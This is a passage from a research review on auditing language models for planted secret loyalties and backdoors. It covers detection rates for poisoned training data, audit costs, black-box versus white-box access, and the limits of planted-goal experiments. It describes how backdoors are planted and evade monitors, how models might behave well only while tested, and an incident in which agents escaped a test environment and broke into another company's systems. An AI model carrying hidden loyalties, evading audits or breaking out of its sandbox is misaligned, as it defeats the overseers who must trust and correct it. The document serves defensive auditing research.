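Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the finished model. They mixed the conversations that planted the loyalty with ordinary ones, making the planted conversations 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture from 1 to 5 on how concerning they were as training data.

| Share of planted conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted |
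|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The monitor had no description of what to look for, but anyone who read the few conversations it flagged would have found a planted one in every mixture. The finished models were harder to detect than the undiluted ones. At level 4, the fixed techniques succeeded in 2 of 450 attempts on the three finished models, and at level 5, Petri activated the loyalty in 3 of 60 audits.

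The percentages in the table are the share of alarms that were correct, not detection rates. The three samples should have contained about 22 planted conversations in total. The monitor gave its top rating to nine of them, a detection rate of roughly 40%. It gave the same rating to six of about 278 ordinary conversations, a false positive rate of about 2%.

Those rates are good enough when planted text makes up several per cent of the data, but they would be far too poor for a tiny amount in a very large collection. Lamerton and Roger cite research showing that about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. In a collection of 100 million documents, a monitor with the same rates would find about 100 of the 250 and raise more than two million false alarms.

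A loyalty like this one may be easier to find in the training data than a simple backdoor, because it takes more text to plant. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations, whereas fewer than 900 examples were enough to plant a backdoor in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply. But they warn that an attacker could write training data that looks harmless. Outside auditors also depend on the developer for the data, and if the developer's own executives had the loyalty planted, they could hand over a cleaned copy.

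### Testing a short list of suspects

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have the advantage, and gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to deal with than bad goals that emerge by accident during training. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a conference paper, likewise treats the fact that a secret loyalty has a specific principal as something defenders can use.

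Two of Banerjee's reasons apply directly to audits. The first is that few people are plausible principals, so auditors could test for loyalty to each of them in turn. He counts about 25 if auditors consider only senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 if they include every insider with access to the training systems. The second reason is that a principal is unlikely to have infiltrated every company, so auditors can give the same problem to models from several companies and investigate any disagreement.

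Testing a list of names amounts to a series of level 4 audits, and the level 4 results partly support Banerjee. With the right name, 150 attempts produced between five and nine successes on each of the three main models and none on the untouched models, so an auditor who tried that name would have had something to follow up. But 150 attempts produced at most one success on each model trained on diluted data, and Petri could not distinguish the right name from the wrong ones at this level.

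Auditors who also knew the condition could compare names more reliably if the list was short. With the right politician, nine of 50 attempts (18%) succeeded. If each attempt with a wrong name has a 6% chance of success, any given wrong name has about a 0.3% chance of reaching nine successes. The chance that at least one of 24 wrong names does so is about 6%. Among 2,000 wrong names, about five would, and the auditors would have to rule out each one.

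In a real audit the condition would be unknown too, so the auditors would have to test every combination of name and condition. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive even for a moderately long list of possibilities. That may be too pessimistic for Banerjee's shorter list. With 25 names, 100 conditions and 20 audits of each combination, auditors would need 50,000 audits, about four times as many as Sheshadri and colleagues ran for AuditBench. With 2,000 names they would need four million. The list of conditions is a harder problem, because nothing limits its length the way the number of powerful people limits the list of names. Banerjee expects the misbehaviour to be fairly predictable, which would help if he is right.

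Lamerton and Roger did not compare models from different companies. Their results for the smallest model suggest that doing so would be difficult, since the untouched version looked more loyal than the loyal one. Models from different companies disagree for many innocent reasons, and a loyal model answers like any other when a question does not activate its loyalty. The comparison would therefore work better as a permanent check on important decisions than as a one-off audit. Banerjee himself thinks one company will probably pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable models to check its own against.

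He claims only that accidental goals are harder to defend against than secret loyalties, not that secret loyalties are easy to defend against. Lamerton and Roger did not test accidental goals, so their results do not contradict this claim.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

A blind audit can go much better when the system is small and the flaws are large, as a test from November 2026 shows. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke. They then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Each flawed copy either underestimated the risk for a group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had a sudden jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send any combination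 of patient details but could see only the prediction.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three misses were all on the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. Liu and Yang, who knew the three kinds of flaw, also wrote a script to look for them, and it found all 24 flaws.

The models had only 25 inputs, and the groups with underestimated risk included 6% to 13% of patients, so a hundred random patients would almost certainly include several from such a group. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted depends on the content of a whole conversation, so random conversations would almost never activate it. The prompt also listed the three kinds of problem, although it did not mention that anyone had planted them. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their test does not show what Astra would find without the list.

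Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those described something real but too small to matter, and 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, so an auditor who rejected every model with a reported problem would have rejected nearly all the clean ones.

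The order in which Astra reported problems was more useful. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, Astra listed the planted flaw first. On clean models, the first problem listed passed the researchers' check in 6 of 24 runs. Raising an alarm only when the first problem passed that check would have caught at least 94% of the flawed models, with a false positive rate of 25%. Nobody had set this rule before the test, so a new test might give worse rates.

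### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the model. Auditors with the weights can attack a model more effectively, study its internal activity and train it further. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see information about the model, such as its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Developers resist such access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data.

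Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what each of these resources adds to an audit. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could access. The value of access depended on the task.

The auditors mainly needed more queries and larger networks to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access to the classifier's internal activity adds little because the measure depends only on its outputs. In another task, the auditors had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Those who saw only the final answer did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Auditors did better as they saw more of the model's internal activity.

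The third task was to detect lies by four language models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 example conversations but no internal activity, the auditors averaged 0.90. They reached 0.92 with 100 examples and the activity of a single layer, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 examples. Access to more layers added almost nothing to the score. For this task, a developer could withhold most of a model's internal activity without making the audit much less accurate.

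But these auditors had trained on the kind of lie they were looking for. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind it was close to 0.5 on two of the models. More access sometimes made the result worse, perhaps because the auditors had learned details specific to the first kind of lie. This is also a reason for caution about the sleeper-agent probes, since someone looking for an unknown goal has no examples of it to train on.

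Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods on their models, but they suggest that such methods may succeed where queries failed. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that a model's internal representation of a loyalty may be hard to distinguish from its ordinary knowledge about a person. Any model with detailed knowledge of a famous politician will show a lot of internal activity when the name comes up.

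Even after a serious incident, outside investigators may get much less access than these experiments assume. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

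### How far planted goals stand in for real ones

Planted goals may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they trained each behaviour in directly and narrowly, which can leave unusually clear traces inside a model. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out. A more capable model might also recognise the audit as a test and behave well until it ended.

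In other respects a planted goal may be harder to find. Lamerton and Roger made their loyalty so narrow that it appeared only in conversations with extremists. A loyalty broad enough to give someone real power might influence many more conversations, giving auditors more chances to notice it. But their models were small, and they acknowledge that an attacker with ample resources and better data could make the loyalty more reliable.

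The experiments model sabotage more closely than accident, because a real secret loyalty would also have to be planted by someone, probably through similar training. A goal that emerges by accident isn't planted, so there is less reason to expect the same detection rate for it. Even for sabotage, no single rate is safe to use. Changing only the training moved AuditBench's average success rate from 51% to 22%, and a real attacker might use a method outside that range.

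A real case would also lack the answer key used to check auditors' conclusions in an auditing game. The conference paper on secret loyalties mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This looks like loyalty, but a model could pick up such a habit in training without anyone intending it, and auditors could not tell from its answers alone whether someone had.
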